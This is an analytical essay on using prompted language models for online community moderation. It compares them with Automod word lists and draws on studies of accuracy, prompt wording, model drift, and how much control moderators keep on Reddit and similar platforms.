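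Moderators disagreed about, then removed, a comment that begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during quiet moments at work. Its PVI was −2.41, meaning RoBERTa gave it only about a 9% chance of removal. Nothing in the comment explains why it was removed. Decisions that human moderators disputed among themselves generally had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions.

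Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may not be enough. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence. PVI shows that a case is hard for RoBERTa given only the comment, and a stronger model given the whole thread might classify some of the same cases easily.

The six models are also well behind the current best, but a more recent test gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 with full context on a set of Reddit cases where always answering "no rules broken" would score 50. That task was harder, because the model also had to identify which rule a comment broke, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models either.

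Better models and more context should help with banter and quoted abuse, but no model can agree with both of two moderators who would decide the same comment differently. Alipour and colleagues counted the last decision as correct. If the second moderator had not seen the comment, the first decision would have counted instead, and the same answer from the model would have received the opposite mark.

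### Whether there is a rule to reveal

A community sometimes has no settled criteria for "be kind" that a language model could follow, though people who complain that the model hides its criteria may assume otherwise. If the moderators of the exercise forum have never agreed whether "Your form is terrible" is acceptable, a complete account of how a model reached its verdict would explain that verdict but would not reveal the forum's rule on blunt criticism, because the forum doesn't have one yet. Part of the opacity comes from the norm and would remain if humans made every decision.

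Human moderators' reasoning can be opaque too. Because moderators could not always explain what they knew, Abonizio and colleagues had to design exercises such as asking them to walk through a particular decision. Moderators who compared their decisions with their own published guidelines often found mismatches. The logs that Alipour and colleagues studied had no interpretable reason for about 84% of the comments. Long before language models arrived, a member whose comment was removed for being unkind could be left unsure what was wrong with it.

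A readable word list could never enforce "be kind". Volunteers did that job, so to be fair, we should compare a language model that enforces the rule with them as well as with the word list.

This argument justifies only some of the opacity. Almost any moderator would remove the stranger's "You're an idiot. Give up." Cases like that have a settled answer, which a member can reasonably expect to learn. A model's decision may also depend on hidden factors unrelated to any uncertainty in the norm.

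Human moderators also have the advantage of being able to settle unclear cases by talking to each other. Two moderators who disagree about the blunt correction might decide that members can criticise technique as harshly as they like but must not criticise the person. If the team follows that decision next time, it becomes a precedent, and a small part of the standard becomes a rule. Alipour and colleagues suggest that disputes can help teams identify precedents and teach newer moderators how to apply the norms.

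Courts do something similar on a much larger scale. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that legal systems deal openly with ambiguity both in writing rules and in applying them, while the usual methods for making AI systems follow written rules do neither. The paper tries two ways to close this gap: giving models instructions based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes, and repeatedly rewriting rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some early promise, so the human advantage may shrink.

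It is also unclear how often volunteer moderators use this advantage. Alipour and colleagues examined 11,587 cases in which one human moderator reversed another's decision, and found that the one who reversed it had, on average, 51 more days of experience. They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But moderators may also get the last word because of their seniority, and 51 days is a small difference in a group where some people had moderated for years.

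A reversal in the log doesn't show whether the two moderators discussed the comment. If they did, they probably used a private channel, so other members may never learn what they agreed on.

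## How a language model applies a written rule, and what stays hidden

Suppose the moderators of the exercise forum replace their word list with a language model that enforces the rule "be kind". They type the rule into a settings page and choose what happens to a comment that breaks it. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) call this approach policy-as-prompt because the written policy goes directly into the text the model receives.

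Before this, platforms that used machine learning wrote guidelines, had people label posts according to them, and trained a model on the labels. If the guidelines changed, the old labels no longer matched them, and relabelling everything was often impractical. Policy-as-prompt lets a moderator change the policy by editing a sentence. But the labels showed case by case what the guidelines meant, and in a large set the mistakes of individual labellers tended to average out. As Palla and colleagues point out, the prompt alone now has to convey what the guidelines mean.

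### One decision, step by step

To judge the experienced lifter's blunt reply to the beginner's video, the software first puts together a prompt. The made-up prompt below resembles ones that researchers have published.

```
You help to moderate an online community. Flag only clear violations.
Community: A friendly forum about exercise.
Rule: Be kind.
Post: "First squat video. Any tips?"
Comment to judge: "Your form is terrible. Use less weight or you'll hurt your back."
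Does the comment break the rule? Answer (A) for yes or (B) for no.
```

The moderators wrote the description of the community and the rule. The platform wrote the first and last lines, and chose to include the post but not the other replies. The instruction "Flag only clear violations" could easily keep the lifter's comment from being flagged, and the moderators may not know that the instruction exists. Other designs require more output from the model. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) had GPT-3.5 return a yes or no, the rules broken, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

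If the platform rents the model from another company, that company may have added its own instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers as a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the businesses and people who use the model. A community's rule should therefore apply only where it is compatible with the instructions above it. Conflicts will seldom arise over "be kind", but they could for a forum whose members talk frankly about drugs. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it is unclear how often such conflicts arise.

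The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Suppose it gives A a probability of 36% and B 54%, with the other 10% spread over tokens that aren't answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a test of models as moderators, rescaled the probabilities of the two options to add up to 100%. Here A would get 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), or 40%.

The platform can't always get this number. One of the models Hu tested, gpt-5.4-mini, reasons before it answers, and OpenAI's service doesn't return its token probabilities. A platform using it gets only the verdict and, on request, the model's own stated confidence. Where the probabilities are available, they can still mislead. All six of Hu's main general-purpose models were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied.

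Next, the software turns the answer into an action. If it takes the likelier option, the lifter's comment stays up, but if someone at the platform has set it to flag anything above 35%, the same comment with the same score goes into the review queue. The threshold is effectively part of the rule, although it isn't in the prompt.

When a model answers in sentences, the software also has to extract the verdict. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) let models write freely in *PluRule*, a test based on the rules of Reddit communities, then prompted them for a final choice and extracted its letter with a regular expression. For GPT-5.2, they used another language model for the extraction. This step rarely fails (Hu could parse all but 2 of 8,388 answers), but someone has to decide whether an unreadable answer leaves the comment up or sends it to a moderator.

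Finally, the software writes a log entry. Automod's entry "Matched: 'tren'" identified the exact text that triggered the steroid rule. No entry can do this for the language model, because no single phrase in the comment or the prompt determined the decision. The nearest equivalent is a full record of the prompt, the model version, the probabilities and the threshold. Even researchers don't always keep one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, requested the latest version of one model in its main runs and did not log which version answered.

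| Step | What a moderator usually sees | What the platform can see | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the prompt | The rule, the community's description and the comment | Its own instructions, and how much of the thread it included | Any instructions it placed above the platform's |
| Scoring the answers | Nothing | The probabilities, if the developer supplies them | The probabilities and the model's internal numbers |
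| Choosing an action | The action set for that rule | The threshold, and what happens to unreadable answers | Nothing, if the platform runs this step |
| Logging | Whatever the platform displays | Whatever it decided to store | Whatever requests it keeps |

If the platform built the model itself, the last two columns belong to the same company. Even then, nobody there can look up what "kind" means to the model, because its training is stored as billions of numbers, none of which is a definition. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. This would show what went into a bad decision, but not whether the wording, the model's interpretation of it or the combination caused it.

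### The rule in force

The rule "be kind" on the forum's rules page doesn't settle whether a blunt warning is kind. The model has to decide using associations from its training, which included a vast amount of text from outside the forum. A member who reads the page could easily mistake "be kind" for the full rule the software applies.

Two models given the same written rule can enforce it very differently. Hu gave a range of models the same instructions and the same items, half of them harmful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models from 2024. The newer gpt-5.4-mini was less extreme, wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

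Longer instructions don't remove the differences between models. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models 3,014 words of policy text for Bluesky, a social network, and compared their decisions with those of human annotators. In a random sample of posts, 55% of those that Gemini 3.5 flagged were real violations, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6. Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed with each other, but Qwen often passed posts that Gemma labelled rude. A moderator could not tell from the policy text which model's interpretation of rudeness the software was applying.

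A model sometimes seems to apply a general standard of what is acceptable instead of the community's. When Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 95 subreddits, only 13% of its mistakes were false positives. The share was 68% on a subreddit for sexual images, often because the model flagged sexual content that the community wanted.

Kachwala and colleagues give a subtler example from r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city. In an argument over a hotel redevelopment, someone told another member "You must work for Dell" and then called Dell "a right wing a-hole". The correct answer in the test was the forum's rule against accusing people of being paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors". That rule protects people who use the forum, and the insult appears to be aimed at Dell, who was not part of the conversation. The model seems to have applied an ordinary idea of incivility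 and picked the rule that sounded closest to it. The comment would have been removed under either rule, but the same accusation without the insult might not have been.

Moderators can still learn to predict such a model by running the rule on last month's comments. They might notice that it tends to allow sarcasm and remove swearing. This approach may work well for common kinds of comment, but it is less helpful for unusual ones, because the moderators are generalising from examples and cannot check their guess against a stated condition.

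### Changing a sentence

The moderator who repaired the steroid rule could work out the effects of the edit in advance. Suppose instead that the language model flags the lifter's warning, and a moderator adds "Blunt criticism of technique is fine." The model will then probably allow the warning. It may also allow "Your technique is what I'd expect from someone your size", and it could become more lenient about comments unrelated to technique.

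Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording matters, using 2,115 text descriptions drawn from requests for playlists on a music platform. They asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the requests into categories such as hate and self-harm, and rewrote the policy in ways that barely changed its meaning. Policies with bullet points and sections did best and wordy ones did worst. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost the same average accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%. But accuracy within individual categories differed between the two versions, and the model classified some requests differently, which a moderator who checked only the average would have missed.

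The researchers also added facts and examples to the policy in stages, as a platform might do over several years. Accuracy improved on average, but in some categories it rose and fell along the way. With pattern rules, a moderator can add a word to the list about steroids and be certain that the separate rule about short comments will work as before. Palla and colleagues' results don't show that the same is true of a prompt that contains several rules.

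Even a rule's name can affect how a model applies it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tested Jev and Laya, which take written instructions as language models do but return only a choice or a score. In one experiment, the models judged sentences under Facebook's hate-speech policies, using similar past decisions as a guide. Jev correctly judged whether a sentence broke any policy 78.2% of the time when it saw the policies' names, and 83.3% when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary codes.

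Newer and larger models seem less affected by changes to the prompt. Alipour and colleagues tried 11 versions of their prompt on four open models and noticed that the larger ones were less sensitive to the changes. Majumdar and colleagues varied the amount of Bluesky's policy in the prompt, from short definitions of each label to the full text, and 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same.

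The remaining 4–5% of decisions can matter a great deal when violations are rare. In the same study, detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. For example, if a model flags 80 of 1,000 comments before an edit and only 40 of those 80 afterwards, 96% of its decisions are unchanged but half of its flags are gone. In this study, that was an improvement because the models had been flagging too much. But a moderator who made a similar edit to clarify one point might not expect the whole forum to become more permissive.

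An edit to the rule can also have too little effect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight systems on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, so that the same word can express pride or contempt. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and adding explicit definitions changed their stated justifications more than their decisions. Majumdar and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks. It did much worse than the general-purpose model it came from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

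### Giving the same comment twice

Automod's verdicts are repeatable, but a language model's may not be, because models often choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory it always gives the same answer to the same input.

In practice, moderation systems perform almost the same each time they are run on the same texts. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran systems five times over the same sets of 1,300 to 1,400 texts, mostly at a temperature of zero, and found that the standard deviation of their overall accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. Hu also repeated tests with three random seeds, the starting numbers for a computer's random choices, and found almost identical error rates.

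A model's verdicts can change even when its accuracy stays the same, because it could get one comment right and another wrong on Monday and swap them on Tuesday. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that over five passes through a set of graded answers, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of them. Every change was on an answer with an average probability between 40% and 60%. In a smaller check on another model, Luna, two runs agreed on 71 of 82 judgments. These were grades for written answers, so the rates for moderation may differ.

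If the pattern holds for moderation, the model will remove obvious insults every time, and its verdicts will vary mostly on borderline comments, which are the ones people argue about. The lifter could repost the warning word for word and see it stay up. A moderator who resubmitted the comment to investigate might also get the opposite verdict and wrongly conclude that someone had fixed the problem.

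### A new model under the same rule

Automod's page history can help explain a sudden rise in removals. But if removals rise because a company replaced its language model, the forum's history will show only that the "be kind" rule has not changed.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts and comments through two releases of GPT-3.5, from March and June 2023. For the median subreddit, recall fell from 63% to 40% and precision rose from 75% to 83%. The newer model wrongly flagged fewer comments but missed far more violations. No moderator chose this change, whether or not their community would have welcomed it.

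*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "product drift" for cases where a provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name, and "version drift" for cases where the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. Providers reserve the right to make such changes and don't always announce them. Test results from before a change no longer describe the model in use, and nobody can tell this from the results alone. A successful trial on the exercise forum's old posts in September may therefore not show how well the model works in December.

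Using a dated version of a model should help, but it may not be a complete safeguard. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated version of GPT-4o judged the work of other AI systems. The researchers measured an effect in May 2026 that disappeared in all eight repeat runs in June, although the procedure and the version name were the same. They concluded that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. That may be right, but they could not inspect the model, and a change in how the provider ran it could look the same from outside. This is also only one case, and *BELLS-O* found Mistral Large 3 much more stable. Its detection rates changed by less than half a percentage point over about six months.

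Successive models can also differ in which subjects they treat as sensitive. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 most often refused requests involving US political figures, while GPT-5 most often refused those involving abortion. Refusing a request is different from removing a comment, but a political forum has good reason to worry if a similar shift could happen in the model that moderates its members' comments.

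Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can change individual decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity detector 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the test sentences, including some on which human annotators had been unanimous.

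Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison exaggerates how evenly the models split. A sentence counts towards the 34% even if 34 models agree and one doesn't, so the figure tends to rise as researchers add models. Two models picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of sentences, and on the disputed sentences the average disagreement corresponded to a split of about 86 to 14. Gomez and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that any decision that depends on a random seed is arbitrary, however rare such decisions are.

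These detectors were small models trained for one task, on sentences that were often chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to today's prompted models. The underlying problem probably does, because two equally accurate models make the same number of mistakes, but those mistakes can affect different people. To detect this, a moderator would have to run both the old and the new model on the same comments and compare the results.

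### How accurate the models are on community rules

In return, communities can automate rules like "be kind", but early results were mixed. LLM-Mod passed most acceptable posts but missed many violations, and Kumar and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale. They tested GPT-3.5 on 500 removed comments and 500 surviving ones from each of 95 subreddits. Its median accuracy was 64%, with 83% precision and 40% recall. Its accuracy was 82% on r/movies but only 39% on r/askscience, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging a comment on r/askscience often takes knowledge that isn't in the comment.

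The 83% precision depends on half the comments being violations. If only 50 in 1,000 comments were violations, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 20%.

GPT-3.5 was also less likely to cite the rules that Automod handles best. Of the rules that forbid some behaviour, it cited 87% at least once, compared with 71% of the rules about formatting.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) were more optimistic in *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*. They had six open models check over 50,000 posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, against each server's own rules. Experts who reviewed the output found it reliable and useful. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with moderators' past decisions, because it is easier to agree with a verdict after reading it than to reach the same verdict independently.

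PluRule makes that comparison for 1,989 subreddits and 2,885 rules. Each of its 13,371 cases pairs a comment that a moderator had publicly said broke a rule with another from the same discussion that drew no such response. The model sees all the community's rules and has to pick the one the comment broke or answer that it broke none. GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% on this test, where never flagging anything would score 50%. It named the correct rule for 43% of the violating comments and passed 72% of the compliant ones. Adding the thread, the original post, speaker labels and images to the comment improved its accuracy by less than three points.

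The test is harsh in some respects. A model is counted wrong if it flags a bad comment under the wrong rule, as in the Santa Monica case, even though the comment would still be removed. Some of the "compliant" comments may be violations that nobody noticed. The rules date from November 2025 and the comments from before March 2023, so some communities may have changed their rules in between. But the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand and found 96 correct.

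GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules such as "be kind" and 63% on rules about self-promotion. On rules about low-effort comments, relevance and evidence, which depend more on what a particular community expects, it scored between 43% and 47%, worse than if it had never flagged anything. The model did best on rules that most communities share, where its general training is probably an advantage.

The newer models that Majumdar and colleagues tested did considerably better, though on Bluesky's own policy and not on community rules. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing moderation system. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught only 12% of violations, while Gemini caught 67%. Only 2.7% of the posts were violations, so these figures rest on about 27 posts. Among posts that resembled moderated ones but had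 escaped Bluesky's system, the researchers judged 35% to be violations, and the four models they compared in detail caught between 84% and 88% of those violations. None of the four flagged any of 1,000 posts from organisations such as news outlets and universities. This is good evidence that language models can find many violations that existing automation misses.

Knowing what a community likes is also harder than knowing what it forbids. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits to test whether models could tell comments with very high vote scores from those with ordinary or low ones. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random comment from the first group above a random one from the second, so guessing scores 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when it was also given the community's description and the comment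 being answered. Much smaller models trained separately on each community averaged 0.74.

With basic prompts, the language models rejected over 80% of the popular comments, often because they missed inside references, casual humour and the value of personal experience. Votes are an imperfect guide to a community's values, since an early joke can get more votes than a careful answer posted a day later. The comments are also from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are no longer current. But the smaller models faced the same difficulties and did better, which suggests that a community's past behaviour contains information that its description leaves out.

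Past moderation decisions seem to help in the same way. *Asking for It* trained small models on decisions from Reddit and from Lemmy, a similar network, and they identified broken rules better than earlier systems did. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* used past decisions without retraining, by adding the five most similar cases from the same subreddit to the written rules. On PluRule, this raised Jev's accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6% overall, and from 52.7% to 65.1% in the six communities with the most cases. Laya gained little on the full test and got slightly worse in those six communities.

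Jev's scores could also help moderators decide what to review. On PluRule, its confidence was at least 80% for 41% of its decisions, and 68% of those were right, compared with 54% overall. If a forum let Jev act alone on those comments, about one decision in three would still be wrong.

Five old decisions about blunt criticism would probably give a model more information about the exercise forum than the words "be kind" do. They would also pass on any inconsistency between the moderators who made them. Anyone who wanted to know what the forum's rule meant would then have to read those decisions as well as the rule itself, and the software might select five different decisions for the next comment.

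## What moderators can change, and who holds the settings

Moderators control a filter when they can change some outcomes without changing others, which takes more than seeing how the filter works. If a team lets only two of its moderators edit the Automod configuration, the others can read the faulty steroid rule but can't fix it. With a language model, anyone with access to the settings page can reword "be kind", but they often can't tell in advance which comments the new wording will affect.

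A moderator's control over a tool has three parts. Selectivity is the ability to change how the tool handles one group of cases without affecting others. The exercise forum's moderator had a lot of it when repairing the steroid rule. Reach is the range of a community's rules that the tool can enforce. Automod can enforce a rule about title format but not a rule requiring kindness. Ownership is the power to change, replace or withdraw the tool itself, and a company usually holds it. A moderator who wrote an entire word list can still lose the use of it if the platform retires the software that runs it.

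### Three ways to build a filter

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people without programming experience could get a filter to do what they wanted. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, imagined they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. The researchers selected real comments from videos on that subject so that an automatic detector rated about half of them as toxic.

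Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove". A filter was later counted as correct when its decision matched the mark of the person who built it. The tests on Reddit decisions had no such clear answer, because moderators disagreed with each other. The participants disagreed too (on half of the comments, no more than 75% of them took the same side), but each filter was judged against only one person's marks.

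Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. In the labelling system, they marked more comments to train a small machine-learning model. In the rule system, a simplified Automod, they listed phrases to remove and exceptions to keep. The system suggested similar phrases and could catch variant spellings. In the prompt system, they described unwanted comments in ordinary English, with optional examples, and a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 applied the descriptions.

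The table gives the average differences between the finished filters in percentage points. A star marks the statistically significant ones.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts against rules | −2 | +23\* | +11\* | 0 |
| Prompts against labels | +7 | +21\* | +14\* | 0 |
| Rules against labels | +10\* | −3 | +4 | 0 |

Prompts did best overall because they caught many more unwanted comments. They also removed more acceptable ones, which is easy to miss because the precision figures are similar. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments, so 23 extra points of recall means catching about eight more of them. Since accuracy was practically the same, the prompts must also have wrongly removed roughly eight more acceptable comments than the rules did. Someone who hates reading abuse on their own channel may be happy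 with that trade, but in a community those eight comments belong to members.

The time limit probably favored prompts as well. On average, participants writing prompts got within 5% of their best F1 score in five minutes and then improved little, while their rules kept getting better. Prompts led rules in recall by 28 points after five minutes and by 23 points at the end. Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether the gap would have closed, but volunteer moderators often work on a filter for months.

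### Improving a prompt after the first draft

Participants had trouble making any of the filters more selective. With both rules and prompts, they tended to add new categories of unwanted comment, because narrowing an existing category took more thought. This raised recall, but precision levelled off or fell.

The moderators found the rule system's mistakes the easiest to understand. It showed them which phrase in a removed comment had triggered which rule, and when a mistake came from a missing spelling, they could add it. When a word was abusive in one comment and harmless in another, they could see what had gone wrong but had no good way to correct it. The exercise forum had this problem with "terrible".

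Participants often didn't know what to correct in their prompts. One described harmful comments, but the filter removed "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess that the model had somehow taken this as harmful. Another copied an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let that comment through. A pattern rule containing the comment's full text would certainly have caught it.

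Participants also found it hard to specify differences of degree. One wanted to remove serious attacks on someone's character but leave milder ones, such as calling a person a fool. Another tried to separate threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill". Several suspected that the model interpreted "extreme" differently than they did, but they had no way to look up its interpretation.

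Some participants dealt with this by making their prompts more like rules. One told the model to remove texts that call people "stupid, dumb, idiots", hoping it would catch misspellings without also banning other insults. Others added examples, and four people put more than five into a prompt. These are sensible ways to regain some selectivity, but neither guarantees that the model will stop at the listed words or follow the examples.

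When Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the systems for real-life use, no system ranked significantly above the others. One participant thought prompts were better at catching things but still preferred rules "because I know what's going into them". Others preferred prompts or labels. Participants also rated prompts about as hard to correct as rules. The researchers suggest that prompts may suit individuals filtering their own feeds better than community moderators, who have to answer to other people for what they remove.

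The model in this experiment is three years old. A current one would probably do better with threats and be less likely to ignore an example copied straight into its prompt, so moderators would need to make fewer corrections. They would still have to test each correction on old posts to see what else it changed.

The prompt system sent each description to the model separately, so rewording the description of threats could not change what the system removed as insults. A platform that puts all of a community's rules into a single prompt loses this protection.

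### Control for moderators who can't write regex

Prompts arguably give moderators more control overall, even though the effect of each edit is harder to predict. On a team where only one or two people can write regex, everyone else has to persuade a colleague to change a filter. If the filter is a sentence in English, the moderator who knows the community best can edit it, even if they don't know regex.

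Prompts can also express things that lists of words can't. One participant tried to write a rule against personal attacks on organisations. The rule combined a list of attacking phrases with a list of words for organisations, and it caught comments that contained both even when the attack was aimed at something else. In a prompt, the phrase "personal attacks against an organisation" is enough. Participants also read fewer comments while building prompts, an average of 53 compared with 127 for rules, which matters to volunteers who would rather not read abuse.

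However, the experiment shows that much of the difficulty with Automod comes from its interface. None of the participants could program, yet in 15 minutes they built rules with about the same precision as their prompts, because they filled in a form instead of writing YAML. A platform could therefore let many more moderators control pattern rules without using a language model to judge posts.

How much control each tool gives a moderator depends on what they want to remove. Participants found rules easiest for a definite topic. One said that after a distressing event such as a bombing, they would make a short list of relevant words. Participants found prompts easiest when they had a clear preference about something general, such as violence, and labels easiest when they knew what they disliked but couldn't describe it. The exercise forum would probably be better off using a form to handle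 posts about trenbolone and a prompt to handle unkind ones.

If eight moderators can each add a sentence to a prompt, one may undo a colleague's correction without either noticing. A preview makes this less likely if it covers the right posts. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which collects Reddit's own announcements, describes Rules Hub's preview as using "sample content", while Android Authority refers to older posts. Samples that Reddit chose for all communities would be much less useful for catching these mistakes than the forum's own arguments about squats.

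### Two rules out of eight

Moderators have mostly complained about how few rules Rules Hub can enforce. *Reddit mods*, a newsletter article by Ray and Scott, quotes reactions from r/modnews, where Reddit tells moderators about changes. One moderator wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but said that migration was still the goal.

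Two out of eight is one moderator's count for one community, and moderators who are content with a tool have less reason to comment on it. But Reddit didn't dispute the general point in its reply, and it confirmed in its September release notes that the tool couldn't support some rules. It said improvements to the model would let the tool cover some of these.

Neither source explains which rules failed. Some rules, such as a limit of one post per week or a ban on repeated questions, depend on information that isn't in the post. A model can enforce these only if the software gives it the relevant history. In the experiment, one participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the model didn't know what the video was about. Another wanted to remove disinformation about Portland, but the model didn't recognise claims the participant considered obviously false.

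The number of rules a tool supports is also a poor measure of how much work it can take over. The two supported rules might account for most removals in that community if they covered spam and insults, but the tool would be close to useless there if they covered things that hardly anyone does.

A further problem is that Automod often does work that isn't in a community's written rules. Few communities have a public rule against accounts under three days old, but many filter them out. Ray and Scott point out that a karma requirement blocks both genuine newcomers and people who have made a new account to get around a ban. Lowering it lets in both groups. A tool that perfectly enforced all eight written rules would still not filter accounts by age or karma.

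Reddit has other tools for screening contributors. Its Reputation Filter looks for spammers, Ban-Evasion Detection looks for people returning after a ban, and Crowd Control collapses or holds back contributions from people who aren't yet trusted members of a community. These tools may well distinguish newcomers from trolls better than account age does. But a moderator who switches from an age limit to Crowd Control replaces a number they chose with Reddit's automated assessment of trust.

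In September, Reddit extended Rules Hub to communities that had no Automod configuration and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. This is a cautious way to release a tool with limited reach, because the communities that get it automatically have no working filters to lose. For the same reason, the moderator with eight rules would learn very little from a smooth release in the autumn.

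### What Reddit can change

In the same September notes, Reddit warned that, as coverage improves, "some rules that were previously turned off may now be enabled", and promised to contact the affected communities beforehand. Moderators might get the option to switch those rules on, but the promise of a warning suggests that Reddit might do it for them. In that case, a community could start removing a new kind of post without any moderator changing the settings. A warning gives moderators time to object, but not necessarily the power to refuse. They had no such time in the cases where a provider replaced a model without telling anyone.

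Reddit also owns Automod and keeps the record of who changed what. For part of 2026, a fault made Automod's edit history in some communities list a deleted user instead of the moderator who had made a change, and moderators had to wait for Reddit to fix it. A moderator who dislikes Reddit's decisions can still copy a word list to a Discord server and expect it to match nearly the same messages. They can copy a prompt just as easily, but it may give different results with a different model.

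Moderators also used to be able to ask someone to write a bot. Reddit is moving bots from its public API to its Developer Platform, which it says will reduce scraping and automated abuse. It plans to stop accepting new requests for public API access after October 31, 2026. In January 2027 it will start to cut off apps whose developers haven't registered or replied, and in March it will end the remaining access. Reddit invites moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains a bot that their community relies on. Using a bot to avoid relying on the platform could therefore mean relying on a stranger who might have lost interest in it years ago.

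Many moderators have reason to be wary. In 2023, according to The Next Web, Reddit's new API prices forced popular apps such as Apollo to shut down and set off a sitewide protest. Bots that move to the Developer Platform can keep working, but Reddit will decide what the platform allows.

Moderators have never controlled Reddit's own enforcement of its sitewide rules. In July 2026, Reddit said that it had extended automatic enforcement against hate and violence to all English text on the site. By its own figures, this more than tripled the number of enforcement actions and cut false positives by over 40%. Since August, moderators have been able to see more of Reddit's own removals in their logs, along with the reasons, but they still can't change those decisions.

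A community could in principle own its language model. Neumann and colleagues mention gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable OpenAI model that takes a written policy as input. Moderators who ran their own copy could keep the same version as long as they liked. But someone would have to pay for the computer and maintain it, and Reddit would still have to allow the model to remove posts. This is more realistic for a Mastodon server, where the people who set the rules often also run the software.

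### The argument that prompts weaken self-government

Neumann and colleagues argue that communities which hand enforcement to a prompted model lose part of their ability to govern themselves, as well as a few settings.

Volunteer moderators come to know their community by writing its guidelines, arguing about them and applying them, and the norms change as they do so. When they apply a rule, they draw on their knowledge of the people and the place, as the moderator who removed "snitches get stitches" did.

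If a model applies the rules, the argument goes, moderators stop using this knowledge and eventually lose it. How far this happens should depend on the settings. When the software sends posts to the queue, moderators still judge everything it flags, although they see fewer of the borderline comments it passes. When it removes posts by itself, they may see only the cases that members complain about. New moderators would suffer most, because they would never have had the practice. But in a busy community, the alternative may be that nobody reads most comments.

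Moderators who enforce a bad rule notice its flaws and rewrite it. Neumann and colleagues expect moderation to become less effective and less suited to the community when this feedback weakens. They overlook the feedback that software can add. If Rules Hub's logs show how often each rule fires, moderators may notice some bad rules sooner than they would by working through the queue.

Moderators may also reword their rules because a model misunderstands them, so that the guidelines gradually become whatever the model can apply. The experiment on filters offers some support for this. One participant found that the AI did not understand what they wanted to remove, and said they "had to change my wording to match what AI would understand". No one else had to follow that prompt, but in a community that uses the same sentence as both the public rule and the instruction to the model, members would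 have to follow a rule written for a machine.

Moderators could avoid this by keeping a readable rule for members and a separate prompt for the model. The software would then enforce the prompt rather than the published rule. Neumann and colleagues add that some moderators may not want to reveal their prompts, since people could use them to get around the filter. Discord keeps its word lists secret for the same reason.

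Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, argue that a community's practical needs explain only part of where its rules come from, and that its relations with other communities explain some of the rest. Simple software may have influenced rules too. A requirement that every title begin with "ELI5" is convenient for readers, but it is also very easy for Automod to check. A language model can work with vaguer rules than Automod can, so it might reduce the pressure on some communities to write rules that simple software can check.

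The last premise is that communities will depend on outsiders for the meaning of their rules. If moderators word their rules to suit one model and the company that provides it then replaces it, they have to reword them, and the community's norms begin to change on the company's release schedule. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a word list keeps matching the same words whatever the company releases.

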